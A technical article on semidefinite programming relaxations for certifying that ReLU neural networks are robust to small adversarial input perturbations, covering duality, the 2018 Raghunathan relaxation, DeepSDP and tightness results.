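# Semidefinite programming relaxations for certifying neural network robustness

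## The certification problem and the mathematics it needs

A neural network can label a photograph correctly and then mislabel a copy whose differences no person would notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. Testing a network against known attacks gives little assurance that it will withstand new ones. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, note that one group of attackers had just broken seven defences from that year's ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Robustness certification instead tries to prove that no change within a stated size can alter the network's label for a given input.

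Semidefinite programming relaxations are one family of methods for finding such proofs. They replace a question about the network that is too hard to answer exactly with an optimisation problem over matrices that is much easier to solve. The exact optimal value of this problem may understate the network's robustness but never overstates it. Raghunathan and colleagues introduced the version for ReLU networks of any depth in 2018, and other groups have reworked it since.

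### Network, ball and margin

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=\max(t,0)$. With $x_0$ for the input and $x_1,\dots,x_L$ for the outputs of the hidden layers,

$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_i x_i+b_i)\quad (i=0,\dots,L-1),\qquad f(x_0)=W_L x_L+b_L .$$

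The vector $f(x_0)$ holds one score per class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives a small example with two inputs $u$ and $v$, three hidden neurons and one output, $\mathrm{ReLU}(u-v)+\mathrm{ReLU}(v)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$, which equals the larger of $u$ and $v$. Bollig points out that with less tidy weights in the same three neurons, it is already hard to tell what the network computes.

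The perturbed input $x_0$ must lie in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a clean input $\bar x$. Under the maximum norm, $\|x_0-\bar x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$, each pixel can change independently by up to $\varepsilon$. The Euclidean norm, $\|x_0-\bar x\|_2\le\varepsilon$, limits the square root of the summed squared changes to $\varepsilon$. The two balls are a square and a disc in two dimensions, and they differ greatly in high dimensions. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a corner of the maximum-norm ball lies at Euclidean distance $28\varepsilon$ from the centre.

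Let $i^\star$ be the correct class and $j$ a rival. The margin against $j$ is $f(x_0)_{i^\star}-f(x_0)_j$. It is linear in the last hidden layer, so it has the form $c^\top x_L+c_0$, where $c$ is the difference between two rows of $W_L$ and $c_0$ the difference between two biases. Certification then means solving

$$\gamma^\star=\min\; c^\top x_L+c_0\quad\text{over all } x_0 \text{ in the ball, with } x_1,\dots,x_L \text{ computed by the network}$$

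once for each rival. If every one of these minima is positive, the network is robust at $\bar x$. A ten-class problem needs nine minimisations. Raghunathan and colleagues write the same problem with the sign reversed, as a maximum of the rival's score minus the correct one, so in their paper a negative upper bound is the good news.

### Why exact answers are expensive

ReLUs make certification difficult. If we fix whether each neuron is active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it returns zero), the network is linear on the inputs that produce this pattern. Minimising the margin over those inputs within a maximum-norm ball is then a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But $n$ neurons allow up to $2^n$ patterns. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) put off splitting the problem into these cases for as long as possible, and proved several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance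 networks with 300 ReLUs each. Their success shows that checking far fewer than $2^n$ patterns can be enough.

The worst case is real, though. Katz and colleagues claimed that verification is NP-complete, which puts it among a class of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found flaws in the proof and repaired it. The original argument encoded a logical formula in a network and used small sub-networks to force each input close to 0 or 1, but those sub-networks let other values through. The replacement computes

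$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12-x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac12)-\tfrac12,$$

which is zero exactly when $x$ is 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange also showed that a network with a bounded number of ReLUs allows a polynomial-time answer, which locates the hardness in the on/off choices rather than in the continuum of inputs.

Restricting the architecture does not make the problem much easier. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved hardness for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They start from a graph with positive and negative edge weights $w_{ij}$ and build the network $\sum w_{ij}\,(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i-x_j)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_j-x_i))$, which equals $\sum w_{ij}|x_i-x_j|$. If $x_i$ is 1 on some vertices and 0 on the rest, the output is the total weight of the edges between the two groups. The output is positive for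 some input exactly when some such division has positive weight, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. Because the output scales with the input, the construction fits inside any set that contains a small ball, so it covers both norms above. For deep, narrow networks, *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network four neurons wide, with a single input between 0 and 1, ever outputs zero.

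Even approximating the smallest perturbation that changes a network's label is hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves this for perturbations measured by the sum of absolute changes. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of $(1-o(1))\ln n$ for a network with $n$ neurons. Any polynomial-time method must therefore give poor estimates on some networks, but the theorem does not identify which ones.

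### Soundness, completeness and the lower bound

A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust. It is complete if it also certifies every robust input. In *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, Li, Xie and Li (2020) express completeness as the guarantee that an adversarial example exists whenever the verifier reports "not verified". An incomplete verifier may report "not verified" for a robust input because its bound is too weak.

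Practitioners treat a wrong answer as much worse than an inconclusive one. In the field's annual competition, a correct answer earns 10 points, an "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Ladner and colleagues also point to a weakness that affects even careful tools. Many verification algorithms implicitly treat the network as a function on real numbers, but the deployed network runs in finite-precision arithmetic, and the two can disagree very close to a decision boundary.

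A relaxation gives a sound verifier by enlarging the set over which the minimisation runs. Let $F$ be the set of true network behaviours and $D$ a larger, convex set. Then

$$F\subseteq D\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \min_D\,(c^\top x_L+c_0)\;\le\;\min_F\,(c^\top x_L+c_0)=\gamma^\star,$$

since the minimum over $D$ has every point of $F$ available and possibly others. If the left side is positive, so is $\gamma^\star$.

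A negative left side doesn't show whether the input is robust, because the point that achieves it may lie outside $F$. For example, if a neuron computes $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $-1\le x\le 1$ and the margin is $0.7+0.5x-z$, then the true margin equals $0.7-|x|/2$. This never falls below 0.2, so the input is robust. If we drop the link between $x$ and $z$ and keep only the ranges $-1\le x\le 1$ and $0\le z\le 1$, the minimum falls to $-0.8$, at $x=-1$ and $z=1$, a combination the neuron cannot produce. Adding the valid inequality $z\le(x+1)/2$ excludes that point and brings the minimum back to 0.2. Research on relaxations is largely a search for such inequalities that tighten the bound enough to justify the extra computation.

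### Semidefinite programs and weak duality

A symmetric matrix $X$ is positive semidefinite, written $X\succeq0$, if $v^\top Xv\ge0$ for every vector $v$. Two equivalent conditions are that $X$ has no negative eigenvalues and that $X=VV^\top$ for some matrix $V$. If all its eigenvalues are positive, $X$ is positive definite, written $X\succ0$. A two-by-two matrix with diagonal entries $a,c$ and off-diagonal entry $b$ is positive semidefinite when $a\ge0$, $c\ge0$ and $ac\ge b^2$. The inner product of two symmetric matrices $A$ and $X$ is $\mathrm{tr}(AX)$, the sum of the products of their matching entries.

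A semidefinite program in standard form, and its dual, are

$$\text{(P)}\quad p^\star=\inf_X\ \mathrm{tr}(CX)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{tr}(A_kX)=b_k\ (k=1,\dots,m),\quad X\succeq0,$$

$$\text{(D)}\quad d^\star=\sup_y\ \sum_k b_ky_k\quad\text{subject to}\quad S=C-\sum_k y_kA_k\succeq0 .$$

The constraint constants $b_k$ are unrelated to the network's biases. An inequality can be put in this form by adding a nonnegative slack variable, which becomes an extra diagonal entry of a larger $X$. If all the matrices are diagonal, the program is a linear program. For network verification, the entries of $X$ represent all pairwise products of 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs.

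Weak duality is the inequality $d^\star\le p^\star$. For any feasible $X$ and any feasible $y$,

$$\mathrm{tr}(CX)-\sum_k b_ky_k=\mathrm{tr}(CX)-\sum_k y_k\,\mathrm{tr}(A_kX)=\mathrm{tr}(SX),$$

$$\mathrm{tr}(SX)=\mathrm{tr}(SVV^\top)=\sum_r v_r^\top Sv_r\ge0,\qquad\text{where } X=VV^\top \text{ and } v_r \text{ are the columns of } V .$$

The proof requires only that $y$ be feasible. It holds even if the problem has no interior point or optimal solution, or if the solver has not properly converged. Any feasible $y$ therefore gives a lower bound on $p^\star$, and hence on the true smallest margin. One can check this bound by computing $S$ and confirming that it has no negative eigenvalue. The objective value of a feasible $X$, however, is at or above $p^\star$, so a positive value does not prove robustness.

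### Strong duality and the two gaps

If a linear program is feasible and its optimal value is finite, the primal and dual optimal values are equal and both are attained. Semidefinite programs need an extra hypothesis, usually strict feasibility (Slater's condition), which means that some feasible $X$ is positive definite for (P), or that some feasible $y$ makes $S$ positive definite for (D).

- If (P) is strictly feasible and $p^\star$ is finite, then $p^\star=d^\star$ and some $y$ attains $d^\star$.
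- If (D) is strictly feasible and $d^\star$ is finite, then $p^\star=d^\star$ and some $X$ attains $p^\star$.
- If both are strictly feasible, the values agree and both sides attain them.

If the primal or the dual is strictly feasible, the other problem attains its optimal value. For example, suppose the primal minimises $X_{11}$ over two-by-two matrices $X\succeq0$ with $X_{12}=1$. It is strictly feasible because $X$ is positive definite when both diagonal entries equal 2. The constraint $X_{11}X_{22}\ge1$ lets $X_{11}$ approach 0 but never reach it, so the primal has no optimal solution. The dual attains the common optimal value of 0.

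If neither the primal nor the dual is strictly feasible, their optimal values can differ. An example is the problem of minimising $X_{33}$ over three-by-three matrices $X\succeq0$ with $X_{11}=0$ and $X_{33}+2X_{12}=1$. A zero on the diagonal of a positive semidefinite matrix makes its whole row zero, so $X_{12}=0$ and $p^\star=1$. In the dual, the middle diagonal entry of $S$ is zero and the entry beside it is $-y_2$, so $y_2=0$ and $d^\star=0$. Deleting the first row and column of $X$ closes the duality gap. This is a simple case of facial reduction, which *The many faces of degeneracy in conic optimization* (Drusvyatskiy and Wolkowicz, 2017) describes as a search for an equivalent problem that satisfies Slater's condition.

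The duality gap $p^\star-d^\star$ is a different thing from the relaxation gap $\gamma^\star-p^\star$ (with the constant $c_0$ included in all three values):

```
   dual value d*          SDP value p*          true minimum γ*
--------|----------------------|----------------------|--------> margin
        |<--- duality gap ---->|<-- relaxation gap -->|
```

Whether the dual can certify robustness depends on where zero falls on this line. If zero is to the left of $d^\star$, some feasible $y$ proves robustness, even if no optimal $y$ exists. If it is between $d^\star$ and $p^\star$, the relaxation is tight enough, but no feasible point of this dual can prove robustness. If it is between $p^\star$ and $\gamma^\star$, the network is robust, but the relaxation is too loose to show it. If it is at or beyond $\gamma^\star$, there is no robustness to certify. Strict feasibility can remove the duality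 gap but does not affect the relaxation gap, which depends on how closely the enlarged set follows the network.

### How an interior-point solver works

The standard solvers for semidefinite programs of moderate size are primal-dual interior-point methods. They replace the constraint $X\succeq0$ with a penalty, minimising $\mathrm{tr}(CX)-\mu\log\det X$ for some $\mu>0$. The penalty grows without limit as an eigenvalue of $X$ approaches zero, which keeps $X$ positive definite. At the minimum, $X$ and the dual matrix $S$ satisfy $XS=\mu I$, so for $n\times n$ matrices the difference between the primal and dual objectives is $n\mu$. The solver takes a Newton step towards solving these equations, reduces $\mu$, and repeats until the difference is small enough. Strict feasibility fails if no feasible $X$ is positive definite. The penalty is then infinite at every feasible point, so the minimisers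 that the solver should follow as $\mu$ shrinks do not exist. Rounding errors and small constraint violations may still let it run, but its linear systems become badly conditioned. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, warn that the stopping test can then fail to recognise an optimal solution, and they cite earlier work in which solvers returned wrong optimal values for problems without strict feasibility.

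## The 2018 relaxation of a ReLU network

The relaxation for networks of any depth grew out of a certificate for networks with one hidden layer. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, ICLR 2018) introduced that certificate, which bounds how fast the margin can fall as the input moves.

### A certificate from the gradient

Take a network with $d$ inputs, $m$ hidden neurons and no biases, so that the margin is $g(x)=c^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx)$. If each input changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the margin changes by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest sum of absolute partial derivatives anywhere in the ball:

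$$g(x)\;\ge\; g(\bar x)-\varepsilon\max_{\tilde x}\|\nabla g(\tilde x)\|_1 .$$

The gradient equals $W^\top\mathrm{diag}(c)\,a$, where $a_i$ is 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Raghunathan and colleagues let $a$ be any vector in $[0,1]^m$, whether or not some input produces that pattern, and wrote the sum of absolute values as a second maximum:

$$\|\nabla g\|_1\;\le\;\max_{a\in[0,1]^m,\;t\in[-1,1]^d}\; t^\top W^\top\mathrm{diag}(c)\,a .$$

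This resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of splitting a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Goemans and Williamson had published a well-known semidefinite relaxation of MAXCUT in 1995, and the same idea works here. Put $a=(1+r)/2$ with $r\in[-1,1]^m$, and collect the variables in $y=(1,t,r)$. The objective becomes $\tfrac14y^\top My$ for a symmetric matrix $M$ built from the weights. The matrix $yy^\top$ is positive semidefinite and has no diagonal entry above 1. Keeping only these two properties gives

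$$g(x)\;\ge\; g(\bar x)-\frac{\varepsilon}{4}\,\max\{\mathrm{tr}(MP): P\succeq0,\ P_{ii}\le1\}.$$

Since $M$ does not depend on the image, one SDP per pair of classes is enough for the whole test set. Each SDP took roughly ten minutes to solve, so a ten-class network took about eight hours in total.

By weak duality, every vector $q$ with $D=d+m+1$ entries gives a valid bound, so there is no need to solve the SDP to the end:

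$$\mathrm{tr}(MP)=\mathrm{tr}\big((M-\mathrm{diag}(q))P\big)+\sum_i q_iP_{ii}\;\le\; D\,\lambda^+ +\sum_i\max(q_i,0),$$

where $\lambda^+$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M-\mathrm{diag}(q)$, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore adjusted $q$ together with the network's weights during training and added the bound to the training loss. On MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, this produced a network with 500 hidden neurons and 4.2% error on clean images. Its certificate guaranteed that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could push the error above 35%.

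The method did badly on networks that were not trained for it. On a network that Kolter and Wong had trained for their linear-programming bound, it failed to certify 93% of test images, although the strongest attack the team tried caused errors on only 22%. Much of the looseness arises because the free vector $a$ can represent activation patterns that no input in the ball can produce, and because the same gradient bound has to cover every image.

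### Writing the ReLU as three constraints

The second 2018 paper, from the NeurIPS conference, puts the network's own computation into the SDP. Raghunathan and colleagues observed that $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ holds exactly when

$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge s,\qquad z(z-s)=0 .$$

The equation makes $z$ equal to either 0 or $s$, and the inequalities pick the larger. An interval can also be written as a quadratic condition, because $l\le x\le u$ is the same as $(x-l)(x-u)\le0$, or

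$$x^2\le(l+u)x-lu .$$

With these substitutions, the certification problem contains only linear and quadratic expressions. It is still exact, but it remains hard because the constraint $z(z-s)=0$ does not define a convex set.

The next step, called lifting, gives every product of two variables a variable of its own. Stack everything into one vector $\xi=(1,x_0,x_1,\dots,x_L)$ and let $P=\xi\xi^\top$. Write $P[x_i]$ for the entries of $P$ that stand for $x_i$, and $P[x_ix_j^\top]$ for the block that stands for the products of entries of $x_i$ with entries of $x_j$. Every constraint is now linear in $P$. The matrix $\xi\xi^\top$ is positive semidefinite and has rank one, meaning that its columns are all multiples of a single vector. The rank condition is the only part that is not convex, and the relaxation drops it:

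$$\begin{aligned}
p^\star=\min_P\quad & c^\top P[x_L]+c_0\\
\text{subject to}\quad & P[x_{i+1}]\ge0,\\
& P[x_{i+1}]\ge W_iP[x_i]+b_i,\\
& \mathrm{diag}\,P[x_{i+1}x_{i+1}^\top]=\mathrm{diag}\big(W_iP[x_ix_{i+1}^\top]\big)+b_i\odot P[x_{i+1}],\\
& \mathrm{diag}\,P[x_ix_i^\top]\le(l_i+u_i)\odot P[x_i]-l_i\odot u_i,\\
& P[1]=1,\quad P\succeq0 .
\end{aligned}$$

The middle four lines hold for $i=0,\dots,L-1$, and $\odot$ denotes entrywise multiplication. The first three of these lines encode the ReLUs, and the fourth encodes the intervals. This program differs from the published one only in the reversed sign and the biases, which the paper omits for simplicity. Any actual run of the network gives a feasible $P=\xi\xi^\top$, so $p^\star\le\gamma^\star$ and the relaxation is sound.

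At the input layer, $l_0=\bar x-\varepsilon\mathbf 1$ and $u_0=\bar x+\varepsilon\mathbf 1$. For later layers, Raghunathan and colleagues used interval arithmetic, which pairs each positive weight with the matching end of the previous interval and each negative weight with the opposite end:

$$l_{i+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big([W_i]_+l_i+[W_i]_-u_i+b_i\big),\qquad u_{i+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big([W_i]_+u_i+[W_i]_-l_i+b_i\big),$$

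where $[W]_+$ and $[W]_-$ keep only the positive and only the negative weights. The formula printed in the paper lacks the outer ReLU, and soundness depends on it. A neuron that is always off outputs 0. If its interval ran from $-3$ to $-1$, the quadratic constraint would exclude 0, and with it the network's true behaviour.

Dropping the rank condition loosens the ReLU equation in particular. A positive semidefinite $P$ is a sum of several rank-one matrices, and the constraints apply to the sum rather than to each term. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, trace the relaxation gap to this. For example, take $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and add the matrices built from $(1,x,z)=(1,0,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1,\tfrac12)$:

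$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&\tfrac12\\0&1&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

The product $z(z-x)$ is $\tfrac14$ in the first term and $-\tfrac14$ in the second. The two cancel, so $P$ satisfies the ReLU equation, yet it assigns the output $\tfrac12$ to the input 0.

### One neuron

Raghunathan and colleagues used a geometric argument to find how far $z$ can rise above $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for a single neuron with $l\le x\le u$. Since $P=VV^\top$, its entries are inner products of the rows of $V$, which are three vectors $\vec e$, $\vec x$ and $\vec z$. The condition $P[1]=1$ makes $\vec e$ a unit vector, so $x$ and $z$ are the components of $\vec x$ and $\vec z$ along $\vec e$. The entries of $P$ that represent $x^2$ and $z^2$ are the squared lengths of $\vec x$ and $\vec z$. They can be larger than the actual squares of $x$ and $z$ because the vectors may point partly away from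 $\vec e$.

The interval constraint limits this freedom to $\|\vec x\|^2\le(l+u)x-lu$. The ReLU equation says that $\vec z$ is perpendicular to $\vec z-\vec x$, which places $\vec z$ on the sphere whose diameter runs from the origin to $\vec x$. The centre of this sphere is at height $x/2$ along $\vec e$ and its radius is $\|\vec x\|/2$, so

$$z\;\le\;\frac{x+\sqrt{(l+u)x-lu}}{2},$$

and some feasible matrix attains the limit.

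The natural comparison is the triangle relaxation, the linear relaxation built from the smallest triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU over $[l,u]$. For $l<0<u$ its constraints are

$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge x,\qquad z\le\frac{u(x-l)}{u-l}.$$

If $l=-u$, the square root equals $u$ and both upper limits are $(x+u)/2$. For any other interval, the two limits still agree at $x=l$ and $x=u$, but between these points the SDP's limit is a strictly concave curve that lies above the triangle's straight line, so the SDP is looser. The SDP also allows $z$ to differ from $x$ for neurons that are always on, even though $z=x$ is known in advance.

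In a deeper network, the neuron's output also gets its own interval, which can tighten the relaxation. The last column of the table includes this interval.

| Interval for $x$ | Input $x$ | True $z$ | Triangle limit | SDP limit | SDP limit with an interval on $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $[-1,1]$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $[-1,3]$ | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.866 | 0.866 |
| $[-3,1]$ | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.866 | 0.75 |
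| $[1,3]$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.118 | 2.118 |

A linear program omits the constraint $z(z-x)=0$ because it has no variable for a product. For one neuron, this omission does not loosen the relaxation, since the triangle is already the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph. The SDP has an advantage only when several neurons share inputs.

### Two neurons

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary over $[-1,1]$, and let

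$$z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

Raghunathan and colleagues used this pair of neurons to illustrate how the two relaxations differ. The sum $z_1+z_2$ is the largest of $0$, $x_1+x_2$, $x_1-x_2$ and $2x_1$, so it never exceeds 2.

Each ReLU receives a value between $-2$ and $2$. The triangle relaxation gives $z_1\le(x_1+x_2+2)/2$ and $z_2\le(x_1-x_2+2)/2$, so $z_1+z_2\le x_1+2$. The maximum of $z_1+z_2$ under the relaxation is 3, reached for instance at $x=(1,0)$ with $z_1=z_2=1.5$.

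For the SDP, the one-neuron argument applies to each neuron with its own input vector, $\vec x_1+\vec x_2$ or $\vec x_1-\vec x_2$:

$$z_1+z_2\;\le\; x_1+\tfrac12\big(\|\vec x_1+\vec x_2\|+\|\vec x_1-\vec x_2\|\big).$$

These two lengths cannot both be large. By the parallelogram law their squares add up to $2\|\vec x_1\|^2+2\|\vec x_2\|^2$, which the interval constraints hold to at most 4. Their sum is then at most $2\sqrt2$, and

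$$z_1+z_2\le1+\sqrt2\approx2.414 .$$

The limit is attained when $\vec x_1=\vec e$ and $\vec x_2$ is a unit vector perpendicular to it. The triangle's worst case would need both lengths to be at least 2, so their squares would sum to at least 8, but that sum can be at most 4. Either neuron could reach 1.5 on its own. The matrix condition $P\succeq0$ links the two neurons through their shared inputs, whereas the linear program, once $x$ is fixed, lets each output vary over its own interval independently of the other.

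Now suppose that the margin is $2.5-z_1-z_2$. Its true minimum is 0.5, so the network is robust. The triangle relaxation gives $-0.5$ and cannot decide, while the SDP gives about 0.086 and certifies. The dual turns this into a proof that can be checked by hand:

$$\begin{aligned}
2.5-z_1-z_2=\tfrac{3}{35}&+0.5\,(x_1-1)^2+0.35\,\big(z_1+z_2-x_1-\tfrac{10}{7}\big)^2+0.35\,(x_2-z_1+z_2)^2\\
&+0.85\,(1-x_1^2)+0.35\,(1-x_2^2)\\
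&-0.7\,\big[z_1(z_1-x_1-x_2)+z_2(z_2-x_1+x_2)\big].
\end{aligned}$$

Multiplying out shows that the two sides are equal for all values of the four variables. On the right, the squares cannot be negative, the second line cannot be negative inside the box, and the ReLU equations make the bracket zero. The margin is therefore at least $3/35\approx0.0857$. This bound is slightly below the SDP's optimum because the multipliers 0.85, 0.35 and 0.7 are rounded, but the proof is still valid.

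The advantage grows with the number of neurons that share inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues studied one hidden layer of $m$ neurons whose weights are independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, with inputs in $[-1,1]^d$ and the sum of all outputs as the objective. At $x=0$ the triangle relaxation lets every neuron output $d/2$, so its maximum is at least $md/2$. For the SDP they proved

$$\max_P\,c^\top P[z]\;\le\;\sqrt d\,\|W\|_2\,\|c\|_2 ,$$

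where $\|W\|_2$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. The proof sums the ReLU equations over all neurons, which bounds the total of the squared outputs by $d\,\|W\|_2^2$. For a random sign matrix $\|W\|_2$ is of order $\sqrt m+\sqrt d$, so with very high probability the SDP's maximum is at most a constant times $m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m$. When $m=d$, the linear bound is worse by a factor of order $\sqrt d$.

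### The MNIST experiments

Trained weights are not random signs, so the practical gain had to be measured. In 2018 Raghunathan and colleagues compared certificates on three MNIST networks, with each pixel free to change by 0.1:

- a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, trained with the gradient certificate of the ICLR paper;
- a network of the same shape, trained by Wong and Kolter's method to do well under the linear relaxation;
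- a network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, trained on adversarial examples and with no certificate in mind.

They measured each method's certified error, the share of 1,000 random test images that it failed to certify. This is an upper bound on the error that any attack could cause on those images. For a lower bound, they ran projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly moves the image in the direction that most favours a wrong label and returns it to the ball after each step.

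| | Gradient-trained | LP-trained | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error under the PGD attack | 15% | 18% | 9% |
| Certified error, lifted SDP | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| Certified error, linear relaxation | 97% | 22% | 100% |
| Certified error, gradient certificate | 35% | 93% | not applicable |

The SDP gave the best certificate on all three networks, including the two whose training had favoured a competing bound. The difference was largest on the adversarially trained network, where the SDP certified 82% of the test images and the linear relaxation certified none.

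The linear relaxation works well when few neurons switch between off and on inside the ball, because it is exact for the rest. On a typical image, about 20% of the hidden neurons switched in the LP-trained network and 75% in the gradient-trained one, which fits the jump in the linear relaxation's certified error from 22% to 97%. The SDP also relied on the intervals on hidden layers, and its certified error rose above 90% without them.

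For the adversarially trained network, the true worst-case error on these images is between 9% and 18%. The images that the SDP failed to certify were closer to being misclassified, with an average margin of 1.2 after the attack, compared with 4.5 for the certified images. A stronger attack may cause the network to misclassify more of the uncertified images, so the table alone does not give the size of the relaxation gap. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, later proved that a closely related SDP is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions and explained why it is usually not exact for several hidden layers.

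All of these certified errors are based on optimal values returned by MOSEK, a commercial interior-point solver. The paper does not describe a separate check of a dual solution, like the one the two-neuron identity allows, so the percentages depend on the solver's accuracy as well as on the theory.

The SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, against about 5 minutes for the linear program. At that rate, one machine would need more than 17 days for 1,000 images. The adversarially trained network has only 350 hidden neurons, but with its 784 inputs and the constant 1, $P$ is a $1{,}135 \times 1{,}135$ matrix. Convolutional networks, which do better on images, were too large for the standard solvers. In their survey, Li and colleagues judged the SDP bounds quite tight but recommended linear relaxations or complete verifiers instead because SDPs take so long to solve. *SDP-CROWN*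 (2025) still reports that the computation for existing SDP approaches grows roughly as the cube of the problem size.

### DeepSDP: the same constraints with multipliers

In *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) used ideas from control theory to derive a closely related program. Control engineers often replace a hard-to-analyse component with quadratic inequalities that it always satisfies. They then use the S-procedure to look for nonnegative multipliers such that the weighted sum of these inequalities implies the desired conclusion. The identity for the two-neuron network is a proof of this type, and the paper's method, DeepSDP, finds such proofs by computer.

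Let $s_i$ and $z_i$ be the input and output of neuron $i$, numbered across all layers. In the notation used above, DeepSDP searches for a number $t$ and multipliers such that

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{margin}-t&-\sum_j\gamma_j(x_j-l_j)(u_j-x_j)-\sum_i\nu_i(z_i-s_i)-\sum_i\eta_iz_i\\
&+\sum_i\lambda_iz_i(z_i-s_i)+\sum_{i<j}\mu_{ij}(z_i-z_j)(z_i-z_j-s_i+s_j)\;=\;\xi^\top S\,\xi,\qquad S\succeq0 .
\end{aligned}$$

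The multipliers $\gamma_j$, $\nu_i$, $\eta_i$ and $\mu_{ij}$ must be nonnegative, while $\lambda_i$ can have either sign. When the network runs on any input in the ball, the $\lambda$ terms are zero and no other sum on the left contributes a positive amount. The right side is never negative, so the margin is at least $t$. The two-neuron proof has $t=3/35$, $\gamma=(0.85,\,0.35)$ and $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=0.7$, with all other multipliers zero.

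The $\mu$ terms have no counterpart in the 2018 relaxation. They use the fact that all neurons apply the same function, whose slope between any two points lies between 0 and 1. So $z_i-z_j$ always lies between 0 and $s_i-s_j$, and the product in the last sum is never positive. This inequality doesn't help in the two-neuron example, because the SDP's optimal matrix already satisfies it. Fazlyab and colleagues also found in their experiments that pairs within a layer made no difference, but pairs across layers tightened the bounds considerably. If every pair is used, the number of multipliers grows with the square of the number of neurons, and most of them turned out to be redundant.

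DeepSDP also handles tanh, sigmoid and other activation functions through similar slope conditions. For ReLUs, it can use intervals computed beforehand. If these show that a neuron is always on, $z_i\ge s_i$ becomes an equality and $\nu_i$ may take either sign. This extra freedom removes the looseness in the last row of the one-neuron table.

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, show that DeepSDP is the dual of a lifted SDP that has the same three ReLU constraints as the 2018 program, plus the pairwise inequalities. The version they analyse lacks the 2018 program's intervals on hidden layers, so each program has constraints that the other lacks. They rule out a duality gap between DeepSDP and the lifted SDP under the condition that both problems have optimal solutions and the set of dual solutions is bounded. *Enabling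 certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) also uses strong duality to show that its more efficient dual formulation has the same optimum as the 2018 SDP.

Fazlyab and colleagues compared the methods on random ReLU networks with ten inputs and one output, averaging over 100 networks for each depth. The numbers are upper bounds on the output, so smaller is better. Mixed-integer programming, which treats the state of each neuron as a yes-or-no variable, gave the exact maximum for the two shallowest cases.

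| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | 2018 SDP | Linear relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 54.15 | 368.65 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 |

With one hidden layer, both SDP bounds are within 6% of the exact maximum. With two, DeepSDP's bound exceeds the maximum by 24% and the 2018 SDP's by 34%. With five, DeepSDP's bound of 218.8 is 18% below the 2018 SDP's and less than a tenth of the linear bound. The table has no exact maximum for five layers, so it does not show how much of the 218.8 is relaxation gap.

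## How tight the relaxation is, 2019 to 2026

### The single-neuron barrier

Many of the fast certification methods of the late 2010s bound each ReLU separately with straight lines, though they differ in speed and in the lines they choose. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, showed that, with the same intervals, none of these methods can give a tighter bound than the triangle relaxation. Their framework covers every method that replaces one activation at a time with a convex region containing its graph, and for a ReLU the smallest such region is the triangle. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the dual of the triangle relaxation and the Lagrangian dual of the exact, nonconvex problem both have the same optimal value as the triangle relaxation, so solving either dual doesn't tighten the bound.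 In the two-neuron example of the previous section, none of these methods can bring the bound on $z_1+z_2$ below 3, although the true maximum is 2.

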